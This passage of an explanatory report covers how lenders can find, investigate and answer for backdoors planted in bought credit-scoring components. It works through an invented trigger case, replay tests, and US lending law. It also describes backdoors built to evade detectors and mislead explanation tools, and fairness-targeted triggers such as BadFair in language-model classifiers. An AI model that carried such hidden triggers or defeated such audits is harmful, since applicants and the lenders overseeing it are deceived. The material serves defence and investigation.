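| The raw application as it arrived, including blank fields and uploaded files | Rounding, gap-filling or recompressing an image can erase the trigger |
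| The component's output | It shows whether an odd score began in the component or in the downstream model |
| The exact version of the component, with its settings and any random noise | Without these, nobody can reproduce the decision |
| The score, the decision and any manual override | They show which approvals were automatic |
| Later repayments, month by month | Early default is one of the warning signs |
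| Every other version of the same application, with the time and author of each edit | Comparing versions can expose the change that activated the backdoor |
| The broker, device and account behind the application | Triggered applications may share one |

The component's output takes little storage space. An embedding of 512 numbers takes about 2 kilobytes, so 10,000 applications a month fill about 20 megabytes. Earlier versions of an application are the easiest record to lose, because many systems overwrite the old values when somebody edits a form. Abandoned drafts and requests for a quote are also easy to lose and worth keeping.

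A lender that can access the component only through an interface should ask the vendor to keep old versions available for replay. An insider might also alter the logs, so the lender should keep one copy that neither the vendor nor the staff who process loans can access.

### Warning signals

One sign of a possible trigger is an approval when most similar applicants were rejected. For each approved applicant, the lender can find the 50 past applicants with the closest verified income, debts and missed payments. If it approved only 4 of those 50 but the new applicant scored 0.92, someone should read the file. The approval may still be legitimate, because the component may be using good evidence from the bank transactions, which this comparison leaves out.

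Repeated digits or field combinations are suspicious if they are much more common among approvals than among all applications, but they can have ordinary causes. For example, many loans for $1,285 may be for a sofa that a shop sells at that price.

Early defaults by borrowers with high scores deserve attention, because such borrowers should rarely miss their first payments. A cluster of these defaults behind one broker or device is stronger evidence of a trigger, though forged payslips would produce the same cluster. Some clusters also occur by chance. If a lender checks 400 brokers and each check has a 1% risk of a false alarm, it should expect about four false alarms. The defaults also take months to appear, and there are none if the borrowers repay.

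The last signal is a decline that turns into an approval after a small edit. Loan staff cause many of these reversals without any backdoor. In *Loan Officer Incentives, Internal Rating Models, and Default Rates*, Berg, Puri and Rocholl (2020) studied nearly 250,000 retail loan applications at a lender that calculated its ratings from hard information alone. They found that loan officers whose pay depended on volume increasingly entered an application several times to move it over the cutoff, and that loans entered more times were more likely to default.

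This kind of manipulation should usually involve fields that matter for credit, such as income or expenses. A large jump in the score after a change that should hardly matter, such as the last digits of the amount, points more towards a trigger or a fault.

### The same change in many applications

Some backdoors add the same key to every application. Collins and colleagues suggest that a lender that keeps its input logs might find the same change in many otherwise unrelated applications, even when the model itself looks clean. They did not test this on any logs.

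The recurring pattern is in the change, so it may not be visible in the applications themselves. Suppose a key adds 37 to the monthly income and 3 to the months in the current job:

| Applicant | Income before | Income with trigger | Months in job before | Months with trigger |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 2,916 | 2,953 | 41 | 44 |
| B | 4,283 | 4,320 | 7 | 10 |
| C | 3,504 | 3,541 | 118 | 121 |

The triggered values have nothing obvious in common. The lender receives $x_i + k$, where $x_i$ is the original application and $k$ is the key, and it cannot work out $k$ without knowing $x_i$. Averages do not help much either. If incomes typically vary by 1,500, the average of 100 triggered applications is uncertain by about 150, which is too imprecise to reveal a shift of 37.

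If the lender has both the triggered and untriggered versions of each application, subtracting one from the other gives the same difference each time. The untriggered version might be a declined first attempt, a draft, a quote or an independent record, such as a payslip that shows 2,916 when the form shows 2,953. The lender should then check how often the same difference occurs in ordinary resubmissions, because people often change an amount by 500 or 1,000 but seldom by 37.

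If the applicant submitted only the triggered version and no independent record exists, the lender has no clean version to subtract from it. The method also fails for keys that change each application differently, such as those used in the signature backdoor of Goldwasser and colleagues.

### An invented case

Suppose a lender approves applications with an estimated repayment probability of at least 0.5. Over six months, one broker brings in 60 loans that scored above 0.9, and 12 of the borrowers miss one of their first three payments. Across all brokers, about 2% of borrowers with scores that high miss one of these payments, which would be one or two out of 60.

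An analyst reads the files. In 31 of them, the amount ends in 85 and the answer to an optional question about the number of vehicles is 4. All 12 early defaults are among these 31. Only three of the 48,000 applications from other sources have the same combination.

To preserve the evidence, the lender copies the component, confirms that its hash matches the version it vetted, and stops automatic deletion of logs. It also asks the supplier to keep its records. The investigators then run the 31 raw applications through the copy, and every output matches the stored one. A mismatch would have meant that the logs, the component or the surrounding code had changed, and the investigators would have had to resolve that before continuing.

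The lender replays the broker's 60 applications through a reference component that has its own downstream model. This second system approves 6 of the 31 suspicious applications and 26 of the other 29. The lender's system had approved all 60, so a different system was bound to reject a few, and the other 29 provide a baseline for that. The disagreement is heavily concentrated in the files with the pattern.

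Nine of the 25 disputed applications have an earlier version that the lender declined. The applicants changed between two and five fields, always including the amount and the number of vehicles. The investigators restore the changed fields one at a time. Restoring either the amount or the number of vehicles turns all nine approvals into declines, while restoring any other field reverses none. The pattern therefore seems to need both the amount and the number of vehicles.

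The other 16 have no earlier version, so the investigators round the amount to the nearest hundred and leave the vehicle question blank. Fifteen become declines. This evidence is slightly weaker because they had to guess the original values.

Restoring one field at a time can mislead investigators. If either of two fields were enough to activate the backdoor, restoring just one would have no effect, so the investigators would need to restore both together. With the signature backdoor, by contrast, altering any signed detail would make a weak applicant lose approval, and such a fragile approval is itself suspicious.

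The investigators test the suspected pattern on 500 applications from other brokers that both systems decline. They apply the pattern to one copy of each application, and a random ending and a random permitted number of vehicles to another.

| Change to 500 declined applications | Approved with the suspect component | Approved with the reference component |
|---|---|---|
| Suspected pattern | 471 | 11 |
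| Random values in the same fields | 14 | 12 |

The random values show how easily any change to these fields reverses a decision. This control is essential because, in the implementation by Collins and colleagues, even a random key reversed almost half the decisions. A suspected pattern that did the same would have been no evidence of a trigger. The reference component shows whether owning four vehicles is simply good evidence of creditworthiness, and it does not appear to be.

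The 500 applications must be new to the investigation, because anyone who tries hundreds of patterns on the same 25 files will probably find one that seems to work by chance. Even a smaller effect, such as 60 approvals against 14 for random values, could let someone profit by submitting many applications.

If a test on unrelated applications had not activated a backdoor, the component could still have contained one, because a backdoor can favour one applicant's file or require a new signature for each application.

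The replay gives the lender reason to send applications with the pattern to manual review. The result of 471 against 14 also justifies taking the component out of service, whatever its origin. The lender can use the reference component or a simpler in-house model in the meantime. It may also have to report the problem and notify applicants.

Blocking only the known pattern would be a poor substitute for suspension. Sun and Agarwal (2020), in *Poisoned classifiers are not only backdoored, they are fundamentally broken*, found that people who did not know the original trigger could generate several others that also worked. They studied image classifiers, but a lender has no reason to assume its component responds to just one pattern.

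### Automated reconstruction from saved cases

Restoring fields by hand is impractical for a payslip image. *BEAGLE* (Cheng, Tao and colleagues, 2023) automates this step for images. It uses the suspect model, about ten saved images that contain the trigger and about 100 clean ones. It separates each triggered image into estimates of the original image and the trigger. The recovered triggers worked 96% of the time, compared with 45% for an earlier method.

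The method relies on a second model that has learned what ordinary images look like. A lender would need a similar model for payslips or transaction histories, and Cheng and colleagues did not test the method on either.

They also tried the recovered triggers on other models to see whether those contained the same type of backdoor. This distinguished backdoored models from clean ones with only 55% to 83% accuracy, where guessing would give 50%. Scanners built from the triggers' general properties were 88% to 98% accurate. A lender that finds a pattern in one component should therefore not clear the supplier's other products just because that pattern has no effect on them.

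### Why explanation tools are weak evidence

Explanation tools estimate how much each input contributed to a score, and they often highlight the trigger of an ordinary backdoor. In a system with a bought encoder, the explanation has to cover both the encoder and the downstream model, from the application to the score. An explanation of the downstream model alone can attribute the score only to the encoder's features, such as a high value of $z_1$.

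A supplier that controls the weights can also make the explanation misleading. *Backdooring Explainable Machine Learning* (Noppel, Peter and Wressnegger, 2022) demonstrates backdoors that manipulate both the prediction and the explanation. When the trigger was present, the explanation either pointed to parts of the input other than the trigger or stayed as it would have been without it.

They tested the second kind against SentiNet, a detector that uses explanations to find suspicious regions of an image. SentiNet pastes each suspicious region onto clean images and compares its effect with that of random noise, much like the control in the invented case. It distinguished triggered from clean images with at least 97% accuracy when the backdoor was ordinary, but at most 66.4% when the backdoor was also designed to keep the trigger out of the explanation. The explanation then pointed to the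 wrong region, so SentiNet compared that region with noise instead of the trigger. Investigators should therefore choose candidate patterns from the replay and the logs as well as from explanations.

Another experiment by Noppel and colleagues is closer to loan data. A network classified Android apps as malicious or harmless from a list of features, such as the permissions they requested. With the trigger present, it classified every malicious app as harmless. The ten features ranked highest in the explanation were almost always ten harmless ones the researchers had chosen in advance. In lending, the equivalent would be a triggered approval that the explanation tool attributes to steady income and long job tenure.

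Attacks that fooled one explanation method mostly did not fool another, so it is worth running several different kinds and investigating any disagreement. Agreement is less informative, because Noppel and colleagues expect that a backdoor could target several methods at once.

Later findings are mixed. *Revealing Vulnerabilities of Neural Networks in Parameter Learning and Defense Against Explanation-Aware Backdoors* (Kadir, Addluri and Sonntag, 2024) describes a defence that reduced the success rate of these attacks by about 99% without retraining the model. The defence changes a type of layer common in image networks, so it does not apply to decision trees or preprocessing code. *Crushing the Evidence* (Kumar and Kasyap, 2026) reports that, on tabular data including a German credit dataset, ordinary triggers stood out in the explanations but specially trained ones barely appeared.

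Two popular tools, LIME and SHAP, can also be evaded because they submit many artificially altered copies of an application. *SHLIME* (2025) deals with models that detect such copies and produce harmless-looking results for them. A replay is harder to evade this way because it uses real applications with only one or two fields changed. If a tool gives the loan amount no weight but restoring the amount reverses the decision, the investigator should rely on the replay.

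### Fault, weakness or planted trigger

The replay in the invented case proves that the component contains a hidden rule, but not that anyone planted it. Thomas and Francillon, in *Backdoors*, include intent in their definition of a software backdoor, so the investigator must show that the rule was part of the developer's own design. They suggest checking the version-control logs, which record who changed the code and when, or comparing successive versions if the source is closed.

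The history of a rule in preprocessing code may show whether it was a mistake or deliberate. A condition that matches a written business request is probably a mistake in the request or the code. One that an employee added without a request, outside the normal review, is much more suspicious. Even then, the employee might say it was a test rule they forgot to remove. Thomas and Francillon note that manufacturers often describe backdoors as leftover debugging functions, and they use the term *deniability* when the developer can plausibly claim an accident. A supplier may also have unknowingly passed on someone else's backdoor.

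Learned weights contain no line of code to trace, but investigators can still compare versions. Suppose they run the 500 applications with the pattern through the component's January version, which approves 13, and its March version, which approves 471. The component therefore acquired the rule between those two versions. The supplier's records show that the March training data contained 600 new loans with four vehicles and amounts ending in 85, all marked as repaid.

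If the loans came from a retailer that sold equipment to small delivery firms at prices ending in 85, and the customers repaid them, the component has learned an accidental shortcut. If the loans never existed and one employee added them from a file with no source, somebody probably planted the trigger.

The broker's heavy use of the pattern suggests that he knew it worked, but he could have noticed one customer's surprising approval and copied the pattern from that application. His use of it therefore doesn't show which of these explanations is correct. Messages or payments between the broker and someone at the supplier would be much better evidence.

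Investigators sometimes cannot tell from the data whether a suspected trigger was planted. In *Rethinking Backdoor Attacks*, Khaddaj, Leclerc and colleagues (2023) argue that without assumptions about the data, nobody can distinguish a planted trigger from a natural feature. They made hats work as a trigger for "cat" by adding them to correctly labelled cat photographs. They also found that adding a tennis ball to an image could change how a model trained on unaltered data classified it.

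One detection method assumes that the trigger is the strongest feature in the training data. That assumption would be risky in lending, where the strongest feature may be an applicant's credit grade.

An investigation can also stall because the supplier has deleted its logs or refuses to share them. Even clean records would not rule out intent, because an insider could have tampered with only the random numbers used in training. The lender can still suspend the component and tell the supplier what it measured (471 approvals against 14) without accusing anyone of planting the rule.

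## Who gains and who is harmed

Someone can use a trigger to get a loan for an applicant the lender would otherwise decline, or to have a chosen person declined or charged more. An applicant can also activate a trigger by accident if their real details match it. Each case harms different people, and some of them are unlikely to find out.

### Approval for people who pay

The customers of a service like Snoogle's get loans they could not otherwise get, and the seller gets its fee. A broker who earns commission also gains. The lender loses money and may recover some of it by charging honest borrowers more. Some customers also end up worse off, because they owe money they can't repay on loans the lender would have had good reason to decline.

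Suppose 200 people use a trigger to borrow $15,000 each. If 60% of them default and the lender loses 80% of what it lent to each defaulter, the cost is

$$200 \times 15{,}000 \times 0.60 \times 0.80 = \$1.44 \text{ million}.$$

The other 80 borrowers repay. At 10% interest over three years, they pay the lender a total of about $194,000 in interest, which covers only a small part of the loss.

Suppose these loans are part of a portfolio of 50,000, in which 4% of ordinary loans default. The 49,800 ordinary loans produce 1,992 defaults and the triggered ones add 120, so the overall rate rises from 4% to about 4.22%. That rise is larger than the 0.09 percentage points or so that chance alone would typically produce. But default rates also depend on unemployment and on whom the lender's marketing attracts, so a manager would have several innocent explanations to consider first.

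Breaking loans down by source can make the loss much easier to see. If all 200 triggered loans are among 1,000 from one branch, that branch has a default rate of 15.2%. If they are spread evenly over 100 branches, each has only two, and no branch stands out. The borrowers know something unusual happened, but they have no reason to report it.

### Denial or worse terms for chosen people

Applicants will not knowingly add a trigger that gets them declined. Either someone else who can edit the form, such as an employee or broker, has to insert it, or the trigger has to be a detail already in the application, such as a particular name or employer. A broker might gain by sending the declined applicant to a more expensive lender that pays a higher commission. Other attackers might act from a grudge or prejudice and gain no money. The applicant loses the loan, and the lender loses a good customer.

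The lender is unlikely to notice a wrongful decline, because a declined applicant has no repayment record that could prove the decision wrong. The applicant knows about the decline but cannot see how the lender treated similar people.

Worse loan terms are even harder to notice. Someone who pays 13% instead of 10% on a three-year loan of $15,000 pays about $770 more. The lender receives that money and records a repaid loan, so its results look slightly better than they should.

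Lenders often look for discrimination by comparing approval rates between groups. Suppose one group has 10,000 applicants and a normal approval rate of 40%, while the lender approves 42% of a second group. The table shows the effect of wrongful denials in the first group:

| Wrongful denials | Approval rate, first group | Ratio to the second group's 42% |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 40.0% | 0.95 |
| 50 | 39.5% | 0.94 |
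| 640 | 33.6% | 0.80 |

A ratio below 0.8 is a common warning sign. The attacker could wrongly deny 50 people without bringing the ratio close to 0.8, and would need to wrongly deny about 640 to reach it. Even a lender that watched for smaller changes would have trouble detecting the 50 denials, because chance alone typically moves the approval rate of a group this size by about half a percentage point.

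Group statistics can reveal a large or persistent difference in treatment, whatever its cause, but they cannot show that the lender treated every member of a group correctly or identify the people it wronged.

### Comparing individuals

A lender learns more by rescoring its declined applications with a reference component and its own downstream model, then counting how many the second system would approve. Suppose the second group also has 10,000 applicants, and the two systems normally disagree about 2% of declines in both groups. If the second system also approves all 50 wrongly denied people, the results are:

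| | Declined applications | Reference system would approve | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| First group | 6,050 | 170 | 2.8% |
| Second group | 5,800 | 116 | 2.0% |

The approval ratio barely changed, but the share of disputed declines is now 40% higher in the first group. Chance would rarely produce a gap that large. The lender also has 170 files to read, which should include those of the 50 victims. These percentages are invented, and two real components might disagree much more often. The comparison requires the lender to know or estimate each applicant's group.

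Besides checking for surprising approvals, the lender can look for declined applicants whose verified finances closely match those of approved applicants. It can also compare interest rates among approved applicants whose verified finances closely match.

Another test is to copy a suspicious field, such as the employer, from an approved applicant's file into a declined applicant's file, then rescore the declined file. This works only if the copied field contains the trigger.

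### Attacks designed to treat groups differently

Researchers have studied attacks on fairness since at least 2020, mostly attacks that poison training data without a trigger. *Poisoning Attacks on Algorithmic Fairness* (2020) gives the example of a developer who selects training data so that a tool for predicting reoffending is biased against a certain group. It reports that such attacks can work without a large effect on overall accuracy.

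A more recent attack was much less discreet. Chan and Tong (2025), in *Adversarial Bias*, added poisoned records to three datasets, including a German credit dataset with 800 training records, and used gender as the protected trait. They measured the gap between men's and women's rates of favourable predictions. When the poisoned records equalled the clean ones in number, the results on the credit data were:

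| Model | Increase in the gap, percentage points | Fall in accuracy, percentage points |
|---|---|---|
| Logistic regression | 78.2 | 23.5 |
| Decision tree | 63.7 | 21.5 |
| Naive Bayes | 27.3 | 41.0 |
| Nearest neighbours | 15.2 | 18.5 |

(The outcome that the paper treats as favourable occurs in about 30% of the credit records. That is the share of bad risks in this dataset, so the labels may be reversed, but this would not affect the size of the gap.)

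Chan and Tong argue that their attack may go unnoticed if nobody monitors fairness for the group concerned. That seems unlikely at this poisoning rate, because a lender would reject a component that lowered accuracy by 20 points. Anyone who compared approval rates would also see the gap immediately, since the bias affects every decision.

A trigger can keep the bias out of ordinary decisions. Xue, Lou and Zheng (2024), in *BadFair*, planted backdoors in text classifiers that worked mainly for one group. In one experiment, a model called RoBERTa had to recognise toxic online comments, and the trigger was meant to make it pass toxic comments about Jewish people as harmless. The researchers compared this with an ordinary backdoor and with a fairness attack that has no trigger:

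| Model | Accuracy without trigger | Accuracy gap between groups without trigger | Attack success, target group | Attack success, other group |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clean | 89.3% | 2.7 points | – | – |
| Fairness attack, no trigger | 71.2% | 75.8 points | – | – |
| Ordinary backdoor | 88.7% | 3.9 points | 98.1% | 97.9% |
| BadFair | 88.4% | 3.2 points | 91.1% | 21.8% |

An auditor who tested only ordinary comments would find almost the same accuracy and fairness in the BadFair model as in the clean one. With the trigger present, the accuracy gap between the groups rose to 45.5 points. Across three datasets and three models, the attack succeeded 78% to 96% of the time for the target group and 9% to 27% of the time for others.

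The backdoor was also hard to detect. Two detectors that were at least 94% accurate on ordinary backdoored models were only 54% and 58% accurate on BadFair, where guessing would give 50%. Xue and colleagues then changed one detector to search for a trigger within each group separately. It classified 14 of 20 models correctly, but 20 models are too few to show much.

None of these datasets concerned credit. The researchers poisoned 15% of the training data in the experiment above, which a supplier that trains its own component could also do. The result is most relevant to encoders that read transaction descriptions, because a donation to a church or mosque can indicate a person's religion much as the words of a comment indicate its subject.

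The experiment also suggests changing the search for triggers described earlier, which starts from a few dozen declined applications. If a group makes up 2% of applicants, a random set of 36 has a 48% chance of including none of its members, and a trigger that works only for that group would go undetected. A tester should therefore choose starting applications from every group and report results for each separately.

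### Fields that stand for protected traits

A component can treat applicants differently because of their race or religion even if the loan form never asks about either. The language of the application, the type of immigration document or the source of income can serve as a proxy variable for these traits. The proxy becomes part of a hidden trigger if the component penalises a particular value of it only when a second, secret condition is also met, such as an unusual loan amount.

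The categorical encoding in CatBack, by Tajalli and colleagues, assigns each category a number based on its rarity, which could help a component single out minorities. In a nationality field with 9,000 citizens and 20 to 60 applicants from each of several other countries, every foreign nationality gets a code above 0.99. A single threshold would then separate all the foreign applicants from the citizens, even though those applicants may have nothing else in common. This is an inference from the formula, and the CatBack experiments did not test triggers aimed at protected traits. If the component uses decision trees, a reviewer can check its thresholds for such a split.

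An attacker may not need to plant a backdoor to exploit this kind of bias. *Everyone's a little bit racist* (2026) argues that an attacker can use a model's existing demographic biases when it makes a decision, without access to its training data or weights. In lending, an applicant might learn that a form in one language scores better than the same form in another. An investigator who finds such a pattern should fix it, but cannot treat it as evidence that the supplier was dishonest.

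### People who match a trigger by accident

In the previous section's hypothetical investigation, three of 48,000 applications from other sources contained the suspicious combination by chance. The component would probably have approved those three people regardless of their finances. They would benefit if they could afford the loan, and the lender would unknowingly take on risk. The seller would gain nothing, and each unexplained approval would give the lender another chance to discover the trigger.

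How often an applicant sets off a trigger by accident depends on its design. Out-of-range values and valid signatures practically never occur by chance, but a trigger made of ordinary values will occasionally match someone. If that trigger causes a decline, the applicant loses a loan even though nobody targeted them, and has no way of knowing why.

Such accidents can also fall mostly on one community. A supplier may choose a combination because it is rare among all applicants, but some combinations are rare because they describe a small minority. Suppose 40 people apply in a certain language and hold a certain immigration document, and all belong to an ethnic group with 3,000 applicants. The lender would normally approve 40% of these people and 40% of the group overall. If the combination triggers a decline, the 40 people lose 16 approvals, but the group's approval rate falls only from 40%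 to about 39.5%.

Within the combination, the approval rate falls from 40% to zero. If each of the 40 applicants had an independent 40% chance of approval, all 40 would be declined only about once in 750 million cases. The lender could therefore list combinations with dozens of applicants and no approvals, and send those applications through a reference component. Many of these combinations, such as no income and high debt, will have a good explanation. The method also requires enough applicants per combination, because five declines in a row are common.

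### The Equifax error of 2022

An error at Equifax, one of the three nationwide US credit bureaus, shows how widely the effects of one faulty component can spread, though it was not a backdoor. According to the *Consent Order* (2025) from the CFPB, the US consumer finance regulator, Equifax changed the code of a scoring server on 17 March 2022 and introduced "test code" into live use. Some calculations then used a fixed date instead of the current one. If the fixed date were a year old, a ten-year-old account would count as nine years old.

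The credit reports were correct, but some of the features calculated from them were wrong. These included the number of recent credit enquiries and the age of the oldest account, according to an unnamed industry source cited in National Mortgage Professional's *Equifax Telling Lenders Of Potential Errors In Credit Scores*. Scoring models such as FICO's then used the wrong features and produced wrong scores. Equifax also sold some of the features directly, so scores that other companies calculated from them could be wrong too.

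Equifax's figures in the CFPB order show that more than 600,000 people had scores at least 10 points too low, including 139,000 whose scores were at least 25 points too low. Thousands may have been offered worse terms. Equifax (2022) had earlier said that fewer than 300,000 people had scores that shifted by 25 points or more, and that it expected only a small number to have received a different credit decision. The two 25-point figures can both be right, because some scores moved up.

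The wrong scores reached many lenders at once. Money's *Credit Score Snafu*, citing the Wall Street Journal, names JPMorgan Chase, Wells Fargo and Ally among them. A letter from Senator Elizabeth Warren's office cites a big bank where 18% of applicants had incorrect scores, with an average swing of 8 points. At a large auto lender, several thousand applicants had changes of 25 points or more. A borrower who compared offers from several of these lenders could have run into the same error each time.

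Equifax began to investigate after five days and fully fixed the error on 8 April, according to the Pennsylvania Attorney General (2024). According to the industry source, lenders first heard about it in May, and the senator criticises Equifax in the letter for not alerting consumers. Equifax advised people who thought the error had affected them to ask their lender, but few would have had reason to suspect it. A trigger in the same server could have reached the same lenders but changed only a few scores, making an investigation much less likely.

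The penalties came two to three years later:

| Authority | Date | Amount | People with lowered scores |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pennsylvania Attorney General | March 2024 | $470,000 penalty and $15,000 in costs | About 51,000 in the state |
| New York Attorney General | January 2025 | $725,000 | About 76,000 in the state |
| CFPB | January 2025 | $15 million | More than 600,000, by at least 10 points |

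The Pennsylvania amounts come from the Pennsylvania Attorney General's *Equifax Pays Penalty to Resolve Allegations that it Provided Inaccurate Consumer Reports*. According to the CFPB's *Equifax, Inc. and Equifax Information Services LLC* (2025), the federal penalty also covers failures in handling consumer disputes, so it does not measure the cost of the scoring error alone. Equifax admitted no wrongdoing in the federal or New York settlement. The New York agreement also required the company to update its policies for controlling code changes and improve training, according to Orrick's *New York AG obtains $725K settlement from CRA* (2025).

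Some borrowers got their money back after a coding error at Equifax affected their credit scores. Equifax offered to reimburse lenders and insurers that corrected their prices, and dozens corrected them, according to National Mortgage News' *Equifax settles complaint of coding error impacting scores*. The corrections were possible because Equifax still had accurate credit data and could recalculate the scores. A lender that wants to compensate the victims of a hidden trigger needs the original applications, including the declined ones, and a component it trusts to rescore them.

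## Who answers for the decision, and what applicants can demand

A declined applicant has dealt only with the lender. She usually doesn't know which companies supplied the lender's software components, has no contract with them and cannot see what their software did. In the United States, the European Union and the United Kingdom, the lender therefore answers to her and must then recover what it can from the supplier. The law is much less settled on whether a lender must pay for a backdoor it could not have found. The rules below are those in force at the end of October 2026.

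### Who counts as the creditor in the United States

The Equal Credit Opportunity Act (ECOA) and its implementing regulation, Regulation B, apply to "creditors". The CFPB's *12 CFR Part 1002*, which contains the regulation, defines a creditor as anyone who regularly takes part in credit decisions, including setting the terms. A lender qualifies even if software makes every decision. A company that only sells an encoder probably does not, because it neither approves loans nor sets their terms. The answer is less clear for a vendor whose score largely determines the result.

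A person is not treated as a creditor for another creditor's violation unless they knew of it, or had reasonable notice of it, before becoming involved in the transaction. This protects an investor who buys loans without knowing that the lender used a backdoored component, but not the lender, because it made the decisions itself.

Regulation B lets a lender use another company's statistical scoring system if the lender validates it on its own loans once it has enough of them. A backdoored system would normally pass this validation.

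Under ECOA, a declined applicant can demand the true reasons for the refusal, but the Act does not entitle anyone to a loan, or even to a correct decision. If a trigger causes the lender to decline a good applicant for a reason unconnected with race, sex or another protected characteristic, the refusal does not in itself violate the Act.

### Whether the stated reasons are true

A lender has 30 days from receiving a complete application to notify the applicant of its decision. If it declines, the *adverse action notice* must give the principal reasons or explain how to request them. America's Credit Unions' *Adverse Action... What's the Reason?* quotes the regulation's rule that failing to reach a qualifying score is not a sufficient reason.

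The CFPB's *Comment for 1002.9*, the official commentary on these notices, requires the stated reasons to accurately describe the factors the lender considered or scored. The lender may not leave out a principal reason, even if its connection with creditworthiness is unclear. It also may not tick the nearest reason on the regulator's sample form if that was not the real one, according to the copy of the form's instructions published by CustomsMobile. But it does not have to explain how or why a factor counted against the applicant, so "length of residence" is enough as a stated reason.

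Under the commentary, a lender can choose the reasons by several methods. One compares the applicant's score on each factor with the average for applicants who barely passed. Suppose a lender's model adds up four factors, and the lender approves at a repayment probability of 0.5 or above. One factor is a cash-flow feature from a bought component that reads the bank transactions and the loan amount. A trigger in the last digits of the amount makes the component return a very low value.

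| Factor | Average for applicants who just passed | Applicant without the trigger | Applicant with the trigger |
|---|---|---|---|
| Verified income | 0.6 | 0.8 | 0.8 |
| Existing debt | −0.3 | −0.4 | −0.4 |
| Time in job | 0.2 | 0.1 | 0.1 |
| Cash-flow feature | 0.5 | 0.9 | −2.1 |
| Total, after an intercept of −1 | 0.0 | 0.4 | −2.6 |
| Repayment probability | 0.50 | 0.60 | 0.07 |

The method picks out the cash-flow feature, which is 2.6 below the average, while no other factor is more than 0.1 below. The lender would therefore give "cash flow in your bank account" as the main reason. But her transactions are the same in both columns, and the component would have rated them well if she had asked for a slightly different amount.

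The better reading is that this notice is false. Regulation B defines a credit scoring system as one that evaluates applicants mechanically from their attributes and "aspects of the transaction", which would include the component and the loan amount. The commentary also requires a lender that declines people automatically because of one factor to disclose that specific factor, and a trigger works like an automatic-denial rule that the lender doesn't know it has. The lender could argue that the notice is accurate, because its model did score the cash-flow feature and the commentary doesn't require it to explain why the feature was low. Neither the regulation nor the commentary mentions hidden triggers, so a court would have to settle the point.

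Even a true notice might reveal little. "Amount of credit requested" would satisfy the commentary, and an applicant would probably think she had asked for too much. The false notice may be more useful to her, because she can check her bank account and see that the reason makes no sense.

### When a false notice is excusable

A false notice is not a violation if it results from an inadvertent error. That term includes a "computer malfunction" under the CFPB's *§ 1002.16 Enforcement, penalties and liabilities*. The lender must prove that the error was unintentional and happened despite procedures reasonably designed to avoid it, so its vetting records matter even if the tests found nothing. A lender that relied entirely on the supplier's assurances would struggle to show it had such procedures.

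It is unclear whether sabotage counts as an inadvertent error, because the lender did not intend it but the person who planted the trigger did. The inadvertent-error defence does not excuse discrimination. It also applies only until the lender discovers the error, because a lender that finds it has sent a false notice must correct it as soon as possible.

Until 2025, lenders also had guidance specific to algorithms. In a 2022 circular, the CFPB warned that a lender could not excuse a violation by saying its technology was too complicated or opaque to understand, according to the law firm Krieg DeVault. In a second circular, the CFPB (2023) considered whether lenders using AI could rely on the checklist of sample reasons when those were not the real reasons. The agency withdrew both circulars on 12 May 2025, according to its *Withdrawn Guidance*.

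They were among 67 documents that the CFPB withdrew that day in *Interpretive Rules, Policy Statements, and Advisory Opinions; Withdrawal* (2025), without disputing their content. The regulation and commentary they interpreted are still in force, so the duty to give accurate reasons has not changed.

### Discrimination after the 2026 rule

For almost fifty years, Regulation B recognised *disparate impact*. A neutral practice that disproportionately harmed a protected group could be unlawful even without intent, unless the lender had a legitimate business need that it could not reasonably meet in a less harmful way. A CFPB rule that took effect on 21 July 2026 removed this form of liability. *CFPB Guts Core Equal Credit Opportunity Act Protections in Regulation B*, by the National Consumer Law Center, an advocacy group that opposes the change, sets out the new text. Neutral criteria now count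 as discrimination only if they are proxies "designed or applied with the intention" of favouring or disfavouring people based on a protected characteristic.

In the previous section, 40 applicants lost their chance of a loan because their language and immigration document happened to match a trigger. They have no claim under the new rule if nobody chose that combination because of their ethnicity.

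The case is harder when a supplier deliberately builds a trigger against one group and sells the component to a lender that knows nothing about the trigger. Only the supplier has the required intention, and the rule does not specify whose intention counts. An applicant would stress the word "designed", and the lender would answer that it cannot intend something it did not know about. That answer fails if the lender learns about the trigger and keeps using the component.

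Other laws still recognise disparate impact. NCLC points to the Fair Housing Act for mortgages and other home-related loans, and to state laws for car loans, personal loans and credit cards. It names California, Illinois, Massachusetts, New Jersey and New York among the states with strong laws. A court could also reject the CFPB's reading of ECOA, because courts no longer have to defer to an agency's interpretation of a statute.

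Two lawsuits seek to overturn the rule. Mondaq's *Lawsuit Challenging CFPB's Revised ECOA Rule Moves Forward Under Lengthy Summary Judgment* reports that the plaintiffs in the first did not ask the court to suspend the rule while the case proceeds, and that written arguments will continue until 12 January 2027. *Trump Administration Sued Over Rollback of Fair Lending Protections* (Rouzer, 2026) reports that the National Urban League and a Massachusetts association of community developers filed the second on 29 October 2026.

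### Disputing the information behind a decision

The Fair Credit Reporting Act lets people dispute wrong information held by a consumer reporting agency, such as a credit bureau, which must normally investigate within 30 days. This right does little against a trigger in the lender's own component, because the bureau would check its records, find them correct and close the dispute. Similarly, after the Equifax error of 2022, people could have checked their credit reports and found nothing to correct.

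The Act is more useful to applicants if the component's vendor is itself a consumer reporting agency. A company that gathers information about consumers and sells scores based on it may be one, but a company that only sells software for the lender to run generally is not. A consumer reporting agency must follow reasonable procedures to ensure the greatest possible accuracy, and an applicant can sue it directly if it doesn't.

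Another provision applies when information from a third party that is not a consumer reporting agency contributes to a refusal or a higher price. The lender must then tell the applicant that she has 60 days to request the reasons in writing, according to a Federal Reserve examination document. This could help some people who paid too much. Regulation B gives them less, because someone who accepts a counteroffer on worse terms has not suffered an "adverse action" and is not entitled to notice of one.

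### What US bank regulators expect a lender to check

On 17 April 2026, the three federal banking agencies replaced the 2011 guidance on model risk. The new text, the Federal Reserve's *Supervisory Guidance on Model Risk Management*, calls validation of vendor products an important part of managing that risk, whether the bank or an outside party does it. It says a bank should understand a vendor model's design, development data and performance, and monitor its results after adoption. These principles still apply when vendors withhold code and data, which the guidance accepts they may do.

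Compliance with the guidance is voluntary in practice. Regulators will not criticise a bank merely for ignoring it, though they can act if poor model management leads to a violation of law or an unsafe practice. They expect the guidance to be most relevant to banks with more than $30 billion in assets. In an earlier bulletin, the OCC (2025), which supervises national banks, told community banks that they could adapt model validation to their own risks.

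Several kinds of feature component may also fall outside the guidance. Its definition of a model excludes rule-based software with no statistical, economic or financial theory behind it. That could include the preprocessing code and lookup tables where a backdoor is easiest to write. The definition also excludes generative AI, which may include a document reader built on a language model. A bank still has to govern such tools, but this guidance does not cover how to do so.

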